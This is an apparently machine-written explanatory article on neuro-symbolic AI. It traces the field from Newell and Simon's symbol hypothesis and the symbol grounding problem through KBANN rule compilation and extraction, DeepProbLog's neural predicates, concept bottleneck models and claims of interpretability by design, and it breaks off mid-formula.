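# Neuro-symbolic AI and the attempt to give neural network internals symbolic meaning

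## Symbols, neural networks and the history of combining them

Neuro-symbolic AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that combines neural networks with symbolic systems. A neural network consists of many simple numerical units, learns from examples, and computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. A symbolic system computes with named concepts and explicit rules. Researchers combine the two for several reasons, including to improve reasoning, to learn from less data, and to make networks easier to understand. If the parts of a network stood for concepts that people already have names for, people could follow and check what the network computes. Researchers disagree about whether the parts of a network can stand for such concepts, and about what would count as evidence that they do.

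### One task done two ways

Take a program that has to decide whether a car must stop. A programmer who works symbolically writes a rule:

`must_stop` if `red_light` or `pedestrian_in_path`

Each of the three names is a symbol, a discrete token that explicit rules can combine with other tokens and that should stand for something. A rule specifies which symbols follow from which others. Each symbol stands for a concept, which is a property or kind of thing that a person can name, such as "red light" or "pedestrian". Someone who has never programmed can see within seconds that this rule lacks a clause for a stop sign, and the programmer can repair it by adding one.

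However, the rule leaves out a large first step, which is turning a camera's pixels into the fact `red_light`.

A neural network starts from the pixels. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels is a vector of 1.8 million numbers. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple curved function, which gives a new vector. The next layer does the same to that vector, and so on until the last layer produces a single number, say 0.97, which the designer reads as the probability that the car must stop. The vector at any layer is an internal representation of the image, and its entries are activations. A training procedure called backpropagation sets the weights automatically. It compares the output with the right answer on thousands of labelled images and shifts each weight a little in whichever direction reduces the error.

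This procedure contains no explicit rule about red lights. Training may produce a pattern of activations that appears whenever a red light is in view, or it may instead produce one that appears whenever the car in front has its brake lights on, which would give the right answer most of the time. If the self-driving car then runs a red light on an empty road, an engineer can't find a line of code that explains why.

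Grounding is the connection between a symbol and the things in the world it should stand for. The rule's symbols have no grounding of their own. If `red_light` were renamed `x17` throughout, the program would compute the same thing, since the English name helps only the person reading it. The network's vectors depend on the street through the camera, but they have no names. A neuro-symbolic system can chain the two programs together. A network takes the image and outputs one number labelled `red_light` and another labelled `pedestrian_in_path`, which become the inputs to the rule. The decision is then readable, provided the numbers track the things their labels name.

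### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Early artificial intelligence researchers mostly wrote rules. Two of the field's founders, Newell and Simon, explained why this approach should lead to intelligence in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They argued that a system needs to be a physical symbol system to act intelligently. Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns; expressions, which are structures made of symbols; and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to act on the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. Some expressions designate processes, and the system can carry those processes out, which is how a stored program runs.

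The physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, and "necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including people, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system.

Designation was the newer part of the theory. Logicians had come to treat proof as a game with meaningless tokens, and Turing's machines manipulated zeros and ones. List processing, a way of programming introduced in 1956, let the entries of a list be the addresses of other lists. Newell and Simon recalled that colleagues asked which list finally held the data and found it strange that none did, because symbols only led to other symbols. This was a success for a theory of computing, but it left open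 how any of those symbols could be about a traffic light.

Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as empirical, comparable to the germ theory of disease, and allowed that it could be false. Their evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of programs that solved puzzles, played chess, scheduled work and handled some language. They drew the evidence for necessity from psychology, where programs that manipulated symbols could model the steps people reported when they thought aloud over a problem. They also cited the lack of a specific rival, since behaviourism and Gestalt psychology were, in their view, too vague to compete. This last piece of evidence was the most fragile, because a single serious competitor would remove it, and one arrived about a decade later.

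### Connectionism and the argument from systematicity

Frank Rosenblatt had worked on neural networks, the competitor to symbolic AI, by the early 1960s. Symbolic AI had displaced them by the end of that decade, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of what neural networks could compute. Networks came back in 1986 with *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group, and with backpropagation, which made it practical to train networks with intermediate layers. The approach became known as connectionism. A connectionist network stores its knowledge in weights learned from examples, so a programmer doesn't have to supply that knowledge as hand-written rules.

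*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compared the two camps a few years into the revival. Symbolic programs seemed better at formal and language-like tasks, and networks seemed better at sensory, motor and learning tasks, but neither had got far beyond toy problems.

The best-known attack on connectionism was *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, published in 1988 by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They began by conceding that connectionists believed in representations as firmly as their opponents did. For example, one well-known network modelled the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, and its designers labelled each node with the visual feature of the cube that its activity represented. The disagreement was about how representations are structured. In a symbolic system, the representation of a complex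 thought contains the representations of its parts, as a sentence contains words. The activity of a labelled node does not contain representations of parts, even when the label is a long phrase.

Their argument starts with language. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John" (philosophers usually retell the example with Mary in place of the girl). Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book would lack it, because they could learn one page and skip the next. They might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Grammar explains why real speakers don't have such gaps. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, then one pattern, noun phrase plus verb plus noun phrase, yields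 both sentences, along with "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl".

They then applied the same argument to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The natural explanation is that the two mental representations have the same parts, arranged differently. So mental representations have internal structure, and a theory of mind that leaves this structure out is wrong.

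Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a network without structure, in which a vector has one feature for "John as the one who loves", one for "loves" and one for "the girl as the one loved". Each feature is atomic, so "John as the one who loves" is no more related to "John as the one loved" than to "has a handle". A system that can express one of the two John features therefore need not be able to express the other.

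Fodor and Pylyshyn chose to argue from systematicity because connectionists could reject the premise of an older argument, from productivity, that people can supposedly understand infinitely many sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland did reject it, citing how badly people cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity relies only on the everyday fact about John and the girl, not on an infinite ability. Its premise is less certain beyond human speakers. Fodor and Pylyshyn were only "prepared to bet" that an animal able to learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn the reverse.

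The conclusion concerns only what networks guarantee, and later debate has focused on this limit. A network trained on enough sentences might well treat John and the girl symmetrically. The complaint is that nothing about networks as such guarantees this, so the theory would not explain why minds always do it. Fodor and Pylyshyn readily accepted that a network could implement a symbolic architecture, as silicon implements a word processor. *Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the challenge, describes the resulting dilemma for connectionism, which is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity and no alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one. Paul Smolensky tried to escape this dilemma with tensor product representations, which encode structure inside a vector.

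### The symbol grounding problem

Stevan Harnad, a psychologist then at Princeton, accepted most of this criticism of networks but also criticized symbols. He started with a stricter definition, under which a symbol system must meet several conditions at once. Its physical tokens have arbitrary shapes and combine and recombine under explicit rules, the rules act only on the shapes, and the whole system can be given a consistent interpretation. Harnad denied that a thermostat is symbolic. It behaves in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace if the temperature goes below 70 degrees", but no token inside it states the rule, and no part of it could be used in a different rule. Networks failed his test too, because people can interpret their internal states one at a time but the states do not recombine under a formal syntax. The same caution applies when someone describes a trained network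 as following a rule, because nearly anything can be described as behaving in accordance with one.

Harnad objected to purely symbolic systems with a thought experiment in which someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words. A person who already speaks English might still work out what they mean by drawing on English and knowledge of the world, as code-breakers do with ancient scripts. Someone learning Chinese as a first language would never arrive at what any word means, and a symbolic program is in the same position. People can interpret its symbols, but the interpretation is in the people, as the meaning of a book is in its readers. Harnad called the task of giving symbols a meaning that does not depend on an outside interpreter the symbol grounding problem.

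The standard symbolist reply was that one only needs to connect the system to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this underestimated the work involved, since picking out horses from everything a camera might see is already a large part of cognition.

His own proposal was a hybrid. At the bottom are "iconic" representations, which are analogue copies of what reaches the senses and allow a system to tell two inputs apart. Above them are "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that separate members of a category from the things one might confuse them with. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded like this, a definition can do the rest:

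"zebra" = "horse" and "stripes"

Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from this definition, because "zebra" inherits its grounding from the symbols that define it. Harnad proposed using neural networks for the middle step. A network would receive images and feedback about their names, and learn which features go with which name. The car that combines a camera network with a stopping rule divides the work in the same way, and a device called the neural predicate later gave this division a precise form.

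Harnad made two qualifications in the paper that matter for later work. He said that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for models of the mind, and that an engineer who only wants an automated dictionary can ignore it, although he suspected that robots would perform better with grounded symbols. He also described the learned features as provisional, because they depend on which confusions the network has had to resolve so far. If every red light in the training images has a braking car beneath it, the network can learn to identify red lights by features of the car.

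### Compiling rules into weights

While philosophers argued over whether networks could have symbols, a few computer scientists began moving knowledge between symbolic rules and networks for practical reasons. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik observed that using hand-written rules means assuming they are complete and correct, which is seldom true for real problems, and that changing one rule in a large set can have unforeseen effects. Networks also have drawbacks, since they need many examples, start from random weights that can affect how well they learn, and are very hard to interpret after training. Towell and Shavlik's system, KBANN, first published in 1990, writes an approximately correct set of rules into a network and then corrects them through training.

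The translation gives every concept in the rules its own unit. Known facts become input units, final conclusions become output units, and intermediate conclusions become the "hidden" units in between. A unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, subtracts a threshold called the bias, and passes the result *x* through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x), which is near 1 when *x* is well above zero and near 0 when *x* is well below. Towell and Shavlik gave every link that comes from a rule the same weight, ω, and found that ω = 4 worked well. For an "or" rule they set the bias to ω/2. The stopping rule therefore becomes a single unit with two weights of 4 and a bias of 2:

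| `red_light` | `pedestrian_in_path` | Weighted sum minus bias | Activation of `must_stop` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 0.998 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the unit gives the same answers as the rule.

An "and" rule needs a higher bias. If the rule has *P* positive conditions, each gets weight ω, each negated condition gets −ω, and the bias is (*P* − ½)ω. Suppose the car must stop if there is a pedestrian, the pedestrian is on the road, and there is no barrier between them. Here *P* = 2, and with ω = 4 the weights are 4, 4 and −4 and the bias is 6. When the pedestrian is on the road and there is no barrier, the unit receives 8 − 6 = 2 and its activation is 0.88. If the pedestrian is off the road or there is a barrier, it receives −2 and its activation is 0.12. These values are the same for a rule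 of any length, because satisfying every condition gives *P*ω − (*P* − ½)ω = ω/2, and failing one condition lowers that by ω.

Combinations of "and" and "or" need an extra step, in which KBANN gives each "and" rule its own unit and joins these units with an "or". Suppose the car must stop either if there is a bus ahead with flashing lights, or if the light is amber and there is room to brake. If these four facts fed straight into `must_stop`, with weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and bias θ, each pair would have to be enough to activate the unit, so *a* + *b* > θ and *c* + *d* > θ. Adding these gives (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*) > 2θ, so *a* + *c* or *b* + *d* must also exceed θ. The car would then stop either for a bus with no flashing lights at an amber light where it has no room to brake, or for flashing lights with no bus whenever it has room to brake.

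Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described such translations in the 1940s, and Towell and Shavlik claimed only the idea of training the resulting network as their contribution. To prepare the network for training, KBANN adds input units for facts that the rules ignore but an expert thinks relevant, adds links with weight zero between neighbouring layers, and changes every weight by a small random amount. Backpropagation then trains the network, using an error measure suited to networks whose initial outputs are confident but wrong. The rules cannot contain variables, so they can state that a particular pedestrian is on the road but nothing about *every* pedestrian, and they cannot refer back to themselves.

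Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on DNA. One task was to recognise promoters, short stretches that precede genes, from 106 examples, half of them promoters. The rules they took from the biological literature rejected all 106 examples but were a valuable starting point for training. KBANN needed about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of the error it reached with 80, whereas an ordinary network needed more than 50. KBANN also made fewer errors than each of the six methods that learned from examples alone. A second task was to find the boundaries at which cells cut out superfluous DNA. With few examples, KBANN was again about 20 percentage points better than an ordinary network, but with the largest training set it was two points worse. Towell and Shavlik suggested that the rules for this task were too sparse to help much, and that they may also have kept the network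 from finding a solution unlike the one they encoded. If the second suggestion is right, built-in symbols are most useful when data are scarce and can hinder learning when data are plentiful.

### Turning networks back into rules

After training, the weights are no longer all 4, and the network no longer matches the rules its designers wrote. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik tried to recover the corrected rules.

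The obvious method checks each unit for every set of inputs that is enough to push it over its bias. The number of possible sets doubles with each additional link, from about a million for a unit with 20 links to about 10^301 for a unit with 1,000, so an exhaustive search is feasible only for tiny networks. Towell and Shavlik's alternative, usually called M-of-N extraction, looks for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". It starts by grouping each unit's incoming links by similar weight and replacing each weight with its group's average.

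Their worked example is a unit Z with seven inputs and a bias of 10.9. Three inputs, A, C and F, have weights close to 6, which the method averages to 6.1. It averages the other four weights to 1.1. One heavy input and all four light ones total 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is below the bias, while any two heavy inputs total 12.2, which is above it. The light inputs therefore never change the result, so the method deletes them, leaving the rule "Z if at least 2 of A, C and F". In harder cases, the method checks the training examples to see which groups it can drop, then readjusts the biases. The format saves a lot of space, since "at least 5 of these 10" would otherwise take 252 separate "and" rules.

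On the promoter task, this procedure reduced a network of about 3,000 links to a set of rules that fits on part of a page. The original rules had required every DNA letter to match, while the extracted rules tolerated some mismatches and showed at which positions a change mattered. The procedure also dropped a whole family of the original rules, as other rule-correcting systems had done. Towell and Shavlik called the result "somewhat murky" but vastly more comprehensible than the network, which seems fair, given that several of the rules still compared a weighted sum with a threshold.

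Towell and Shavlik's method depends on two assumptions, which they stated explicitly: units are either fully on or fully off, and training does not significantly shift what a unit stands for. The second assumption justifies still calling a unit `minus-35`, after a region of DNA, once training has altered its weights. They examined their trained networks and reported that both assumptions held. They also said that networks starting from random weights violate them, which restricted the method to networks that KBANN had built, where it could recover only names that people had already assigned.

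Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, removed the restriction by no longer looking at the units. Their algorithm, TREPAN, gives the network many inputs, records the outputs, and uses them to grow a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in a decision. Craven (1996), in the doctoral thesis that developed the method, treated extraction as a learning problem in which the network is the thing to be learned. For a network in a car, such a procedure might find that checking first for a red light and then for a pedestrian reproduces nearly all of the network's decisions. Since TREPAN needs only inputs and outputs, it applies to networks of any design, and Craven and Shavlik reported that it scaled well to large networks and to inputs with many dimensions.

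They also reported that the trees had high fidelity to their networks. Fidelity measures how well extracted rules mimic the network's behaviour. If a tree and a network give the same answer on 95 images out of 100, the fidelity is 95 per cent, whether or not the answers are right. Accuracy measures how often the answers are right, and more accurate rules can have lower fidelity. Towell and Shavlik's extracted rules made no more errors on new DNA than the network did, and in earlier tests they made fewer, apparently because extraction removed quirks the network had picked up from its training examples. Rules that are more accurate than the network on new cases must disagree with it on some of them, so an engineer who wants the best classifier would choose different rules from one who wants a true account of the network.

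Fidelity is also a weaker standard than what researchers now call faithfulness, which requires an explanation to describe what the system computes internally. A tree can match every one of the network's answers while computing them in a completely different way.

Extraction did not become standard practice. Four years after TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik (1999) wrote in *Rule Extraction* that nearly a decade of active research had made less of an impact than it should have. Each difficulty then got worse as networks grew. Searching the links became hopeless, and networks trained from random weights had no labelled units to start from. Querying still worked, but a tree explains a network only if people can interpret its tests. A biologist can interpret "the letter at position −36 is T", but "pixel 412,077 is brighter than 0.3" means nothing to anyone, so a tree over pixels could have perfect fidelity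 without explaining the network.

### Neuro-symbolic AI up to 2026

Work on hybrids continued on a small scale. Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha published CILP, which combined backpropagation with logic programming, in 1999, and a regular workshop series began in 2005. After deep learning took over most of the field in the 2010s, researchers developed systems such as DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, which make logical reasoning differentiable, meaning that backpropagation can pass through it. In a 2023 article, Garcez and Luís Lamb called the programme "the 3rd wave", counting symbolic AI as the first and neural networks as the second.

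"Neuro-symbolic" now covers systems with very little in common. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist, sorted them into six types by how the neural and symbolic parts fit together, and his notation has become the usual shorthand:

| Kautz's type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Neuro symbolic | Words go in and words come out, with a network in between | Large language models such as GPT-3 |
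| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic procedure calls on a network | AlphaGo, where a tree search uses networks to judge positions in the board game Go |
| Neuro \| Symbolic | A network turns raw data into symbols, and a symbolic system reasons over them | The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner |
| Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | A symbolic system produces training data for a network | A network that learns algebra from problems solved by algebra software |
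| Neuro_Symbolic | Rules determine the structure of the network | Logic Tensor Networks |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | Symbolic reasoning takes place inside a network | Garcez and Lamb's networks for modal and temporal logic |

The car with a camera network and a stopping rule belongs to the third type, and KBANN fits the fifth. The first type is so broad that it includes every chatbot. Kautz's scheme sorts systems by how their parts are connected and does not cover whether their symbols are grounded or whether anyone can understand the result. In a language model, the input and output tokens are ordinary pieces of text, but the vectors in the many layers between them have no names.

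Advocates of neuro-symbolic AI give four main aims. The first is greater reliability, which since 2020 has increasingly meant language models that make fewer things up. The second is systems that learn from less data because people can supply some of the knowledge directly. The third is sound reasoning in cases unlike the training examples. Leslie Valiant, a theorist of machine learning, described this in 2003 as the problem of reconciling the statistical nature of learning with the logical nature of reasoning. The fourth is systems that can explain their answers.

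Progress on these aims has been uneven. Programs that pair a network with an exact symbolic checker have done very well. In 2026, AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that combines language models with a theorem prover, solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Amazon has applied neuro-symbolic methods in warehouse robots and in a shopping assistant. But a theorem prover confirms that a proof is correct without showing how the network found it, so this kind of success does little to explain the network. Extracting symbolic knowledge from trained networks, which Towell and Shavlik attempted in Wisconsin in the 1990s, remains the main computational bottleneck for using neuro-symbolic AI at large scale.

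### Tools for looking inside networks

Much of the recent work on that problem comes from outside the neuro-symbolic tradition. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained network's behaviour through its internal computation, has its own vocabulary.

A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that researchers take to encode one concept. In the driving network, "red light" might correspond to a combination of several hundred activations that grows stronger when a red light comes into view.

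A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. If a probe can predict from the tenth layer whether a red light is present, then that layer contains the information, although the network may not use it.

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. It produces candidate features, which people or other models then try to name.

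In a causal intervention, researchers change an internal representation and observe whether the output changes as they predicted. If a pattern in a self-driving car's network represents a red light, erasing it should make the car drive through a red light, and adding it should make the car stop on an open road.

Researchers have tried to give the inside of a network symbolic meaning in two ways. Some build symbols in by deciding before training which parts of the system will stand for which concepts, as Towell and Shavlik did with KBANN. The question is then whether those parts still stand for those concepts after training. Others train an ordinary network and try to read symbols out of it. They have to show that the symbols describe what the network computes, and it may be much easier to find a description that only fits its outputs.

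## The view that networks should be built around named symbols

The basic argument for building symbols into networks is that if people want to check a driving system in terms of red lights and pedestrians, the most direct way is to make the system compute with symbols for them. Supporters want systems that learn with networks and reason with named symbols, not a return to programs written entirely by hand.

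Learning and reasoning suit different representations, as d'Avila Garcez and Lamb explain in *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020), the preprint of their "3rd wave" article. A localist representation gives each concept its own identifier, such as `red_light`. A distributed representation encodes concepts as vectors of continuous values, which training can adjust a little at a time. Distributed representations are therefore better for learning, but d'Avila Garcez and Lamb prefer localist ones for reasoning. Suppose a large network has learned f(x) = x from examples. Its answers may be close for numbers like those in the examples and far off for others. Once someone recognises the function, a single line of code can compute it exactly for every number, and one could argue that the network is then superfluous.

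This implies translating in both directions, which d'Avila Garcez and Lamb compare to a compiler that turns rules into a network and a decompiler that turns the network back into rules. KBANN and M-of-N extraction were an early example of such a pair. In *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025) propose a cycle of extracting symbolic descriptions while the network learns, reasoning formally about them, and putting the results back into a smaller network. Users could then question a system and intervene while it was still learning.

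Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, make the broadest recent case. They object that people can't easily tell how a network reached a prediction, that experts can't easily add what they know, and that a network can assign probability to an answer that breaks a safety rule. They also argue that language models reason unreliably, but the studies they cite tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models reason far better, so this argument is now much weaker. The objection about opacity still applies, because a network can be right every time without anyone knowing why. Belle and Marcus think neuro-symbolic AI may be the only approach that addresses these problems, though they deny that it is a "magic bullet" for trustworthiness.

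### Neural predicates

Luc De Raedt's group at KU Leuven in Belgium designed one of the cleanest ways to join a network to a set of rules. The group introduced it in *DeepProbLog* (2018) and described it more fully in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019). They started from ProbLog, a programming language in which each fact can carry a probability, and made what they called the smallest extension that would include networks. DeepProbLog allows a network to supply probabilities that a programmer would write by hand in ProbLog. A logical statement whose probability comes from a network is called a neural predicate.

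Their standard example is addition. The input is two images of handwritten digits, and the training label is only the sum. Nobody tells the system which digit either image shows. In simplified notation, the program is:

```
digit(Image, N)      with the probability the network gives to N
addition(A, B, Sum)  if digit(A, X) and digit(B, Y) and Sum = X + Y
```

Suppose that the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 for "1" and 0.1 for "7", and gives the second image 0.8 for "2" and 0.2 for "3". The program treats the two readings as independent and multiplies their probabilities:

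| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 9 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 10 |

So P(sum = 3) = 0.72. If several pairs give the same sum, the program adds their probabilities. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, the first image has probability 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the second has probability 0.2 of being a 0 and 0.6 of being a 1. The sum is 1 if the digits are 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, so P(sum = 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.

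Because the program has turned the rule into multiplications and additions, backpropagation can pass through it. Say the label for the first pair of images is 3. The error is −ln P(sum = 3), which is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. The chain rule of calculus splits the effect of any network weight *w* on this error into three factors, and adds up the results over all the digit probabilities *p*:

(change in error per change in P) × (change in P per change in *p*) × (change in *p* per change in *w*)

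The first factor is −1/0.72, or about −1.39, so the error falls as P rises. The second factor comes from the rule, which makes P the product of the two readings. P's rate of change is therefore 0.8 with respect to "the first digit is 1" and 0.9 with respect to "the second digit is 2". The third factor comes from ordinary backpropagation inside the digit network.

The network's last layer turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The combined correction to each score is proportional to the digit's probability once the sum is known, minus the probability the network gave it. Among the readings in the table, only 1 and 2 add up to 3, so on the first image the score for "1" goes up by 0.1 and the score for "7" goes down by 0.1. On the second image, where the network gave the correct digit a lower probability, the score for "2" goes up by 0.2 and the score for "3" goes down by 0.2.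 If training moved the scores by exactly these amounts, P(sum = 3) would rise from 0.72 to about 0.79. The network would have received the same corrections if someone had labelled the images "1" and "2".

The network in this example already reads digits fairly well. Early in training, a label of 3 fits 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0 about equally well. On some tasks, the network learns wrong readings that still produce right answers, which researchers call reasoning shortcuts.

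An engineer can also reuse the trained digit reader in another program. Manhaeve and colleagues put theirs into a program for adding two-digit numbers, and without further training it did about as well as one trained on the longer sums. An ordinary network for the original task has 19 outputs, one for each sum from 0 to 18, and none for individual digits, so it has no digit reader to reuse.

Abductive learning, another design, does this kind of training without turning the rules into arithmetic. The system searches for the smallest change to the network's reading that makes it fit the label. If the network reads 7 and 2 but the labeled sum is 3, the system changes the 7 to a 1, then trains the network on 1 and 2 as if a person had supplied them.

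### Concept bottleneck models

Many experts could not write down the rule that takes them from what they see to what they conclude, as anyone can for addition. A concept bottleneck model keeps the named concepts and learns the rest. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a map *g* from the input to a list of concepts, followed by a map *f* from the concepts to the answer. For an input *x*, the model's answer is *f*(*g*(*x*)), so *f* receives information about the input only through the concepts.

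A designer can turn almost any network into such a model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty during training whenever a unit's output differs from a human label for its concept. Koh and colleagues did this to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They also did it to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

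They trained the maps in three ways. An independent model learns *f* from the true concepts and *g* from the images, separately. A sequential model learns *g* first and then learns *f* from *g*'s predictions, including its mistakes. A joint model learns both at once by minimising

error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

where λ is a number the designer picks. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary network with no reason to respect the concept names. When λ is very large, it behaves like the sequential model.

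Suppose the model predicts a bone spur, but a radiologist recognises the spot on the X-ray as an image artefact. The radiologist can correct the concept by changing that one value and running *f* again. In a toy version, the grade is the score for joint narrowing plus 0.8 times the score for bone spurs. If the model predicts 1 for narrowing and 2 for bone spurs, the grade is 2.6. Setting bone spurs to 0 lowers it to 1. Changing a value this way can also be used to answer questions about the model, such as whether it would still have predicted severe arthritis if it had found no bone spur.

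This works only if the answer depends on the concepts alone. Some networks predict concepts as an extra output alongside the answer, so changing a concept does not change the answer. Others use the concepts but also keep a direct route from the pixels to the answer, which may still carry information about the bone spur after the radiologist has removed it from the concepts.

The radiologist learns what the model's grade depends on, which may differ from what causes the disease. Koh and colleagues imagine that swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. A model could still make good use of swelling, and correcting the model's estimate of it could make the grade more accurate, even though reducing a patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

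Koh and colleagues also tried training an ordinary network and then looking for the concepts with linear probes. On the X-rays, the best probe had a typical error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the concept bottleneck model. On the birds, probes got about 9 per cent of attributes wrong, compared with about 3 per cent for the bottleneck models. They added that even with an accurate probe, it would be unclear how to change the network's activations so that only one concept changed. These results are good evidence for building concepts in when experts already agree on them. However, they cover only simple probes on two image tasks, and methods for changing activations have since become a research field.

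The second map can also be hard to read. For the birds, *f* was a single layer of weights, so a person can look up how much each attribute counts towards each species. For the X-rays, it was a small three-layer network. A radiologist can change its inputs and see how the output changes, but can't read the network the way one can read the rule for addition.

A more practical problem is that someone has to label the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a 2023 method that replaces human labels with computed scores. A language model proposes the concepts, and a second model, CLIP, scores how well each image matches each concept's name. The same paper also describes a risk that extra information about the input can leak through the concept values, so that the answer relies on information the concept names don't describe.

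### Rules in the training loss

Some designs use rules only during training. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains the semantic loss and several related methods. The semantic loss penalises a network for giving probability to concepts that conflict with the label under the rules. For example, suppose a network trained with the stopping rule gives a probability of 0.9 to `red_light` and 0.2 to `pedestrian_in_path`. The chance that at least one is present is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the label is "stop", the penalty is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. If the label is "drive on", only the case with neither fits, and the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. Logic tensor networks also turn rules into a training objective, but they use fuzzy logic, in which a statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In a common version, "and" means multiplication,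 so if `red_light` has a truth of 0.9, "`red_light` and `red_light`" has a truth of 0.81, although the two statements are logically equivalent.

With the semantic loss, the engineer can discard the rule after training, because the network computes its decision without it. The rule remains only through its influence on millions of weights. The network may still output a value for `red_light` next to its decision, but it doesn't use that value to make the decision. Nobody can check whether a particular decision followed the rule, or add a clause for stop signs without retraining the network. The network may also break the rule on new images, as Belle and Marcus concede. Logic tensor networks leave more to inspect. They also use the rules when they make predictions, and a user can write a new logical statement and test how well the trained network satisfies it, though a good score shows only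 that the network's outputs fit the statement.

### The claim of interpretability by design

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that neuro-symbolic models can typically count as "interpretable by design" if the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. In a system with neural predicates, a person can then trace each answer to the symbols that produced it and see how the rules combined them. The paper came out of a workshop held in October 2026 by CNRS, the French national research organisation.

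In the car's trace, the network gave `red_light` a probability of 0.9 and `pedestrian_in_path` 0.2. The rule is to stop for either, so the probability of stopping was 0.92. A passenger who could see that the light was green would know which number was wrong. If the rule itself seemed wrong, a programmer could change it without changing the network.

The condition on complexity is needed because a derivation with 100,000 steps is too long to follow, even if every step has a named symbol. The condition on meaning matters even when the trace is one line long. If `red_light` also responds to pedestrians, the trace will wrongly show a red light as the reason when the car correctly stops for a pedestrian.

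Marra and colleagues also state that the trace, though faithful to the symbolic computation, does not explain how the network produced its symbols. The car's trace, for example, does not show how 1.8 million pixel values became 0.9. To explain that step, they point to methods from mechanistic interpretability, such as finding the circuits inside a network that carry out a computation. Building in symbols therefore reduces the need to interpret networks but does not remove it. It helps more when the hard part of a task is symbolic. Recognising a red light in heavy rain is harder than deciding to stop for one, so the car's trace explains only the easier part. In a system that plans deliveries for 500 vans, most of the difficulty might be in the symbolic part.

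Explicit symbols can also stop a bad action, which an explanation can't do. Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging a network to follow a rule, as a training penalty does, and enforcing the rule while the system runs. A "shield" is a separate layer that checks each proposed action against a formal specification and can reject or repair the action. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about perception, so a shield that forbids driving at pedestrians will not help if the network fails to detect one.

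Tran and colleagues want to build such checks out of networks whose behaviour people can prove. They translate logical formulas into a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of network that assigns a number called energy to every combination of its inputs and favours combinations with low energy. Take the formula "green light and no pedestrian", and write *x*₁ for the green light and *x*₂ for the pedestrian, each either 0 or 1. The energy is

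−ln(1 + exp(*c*(*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.5)))

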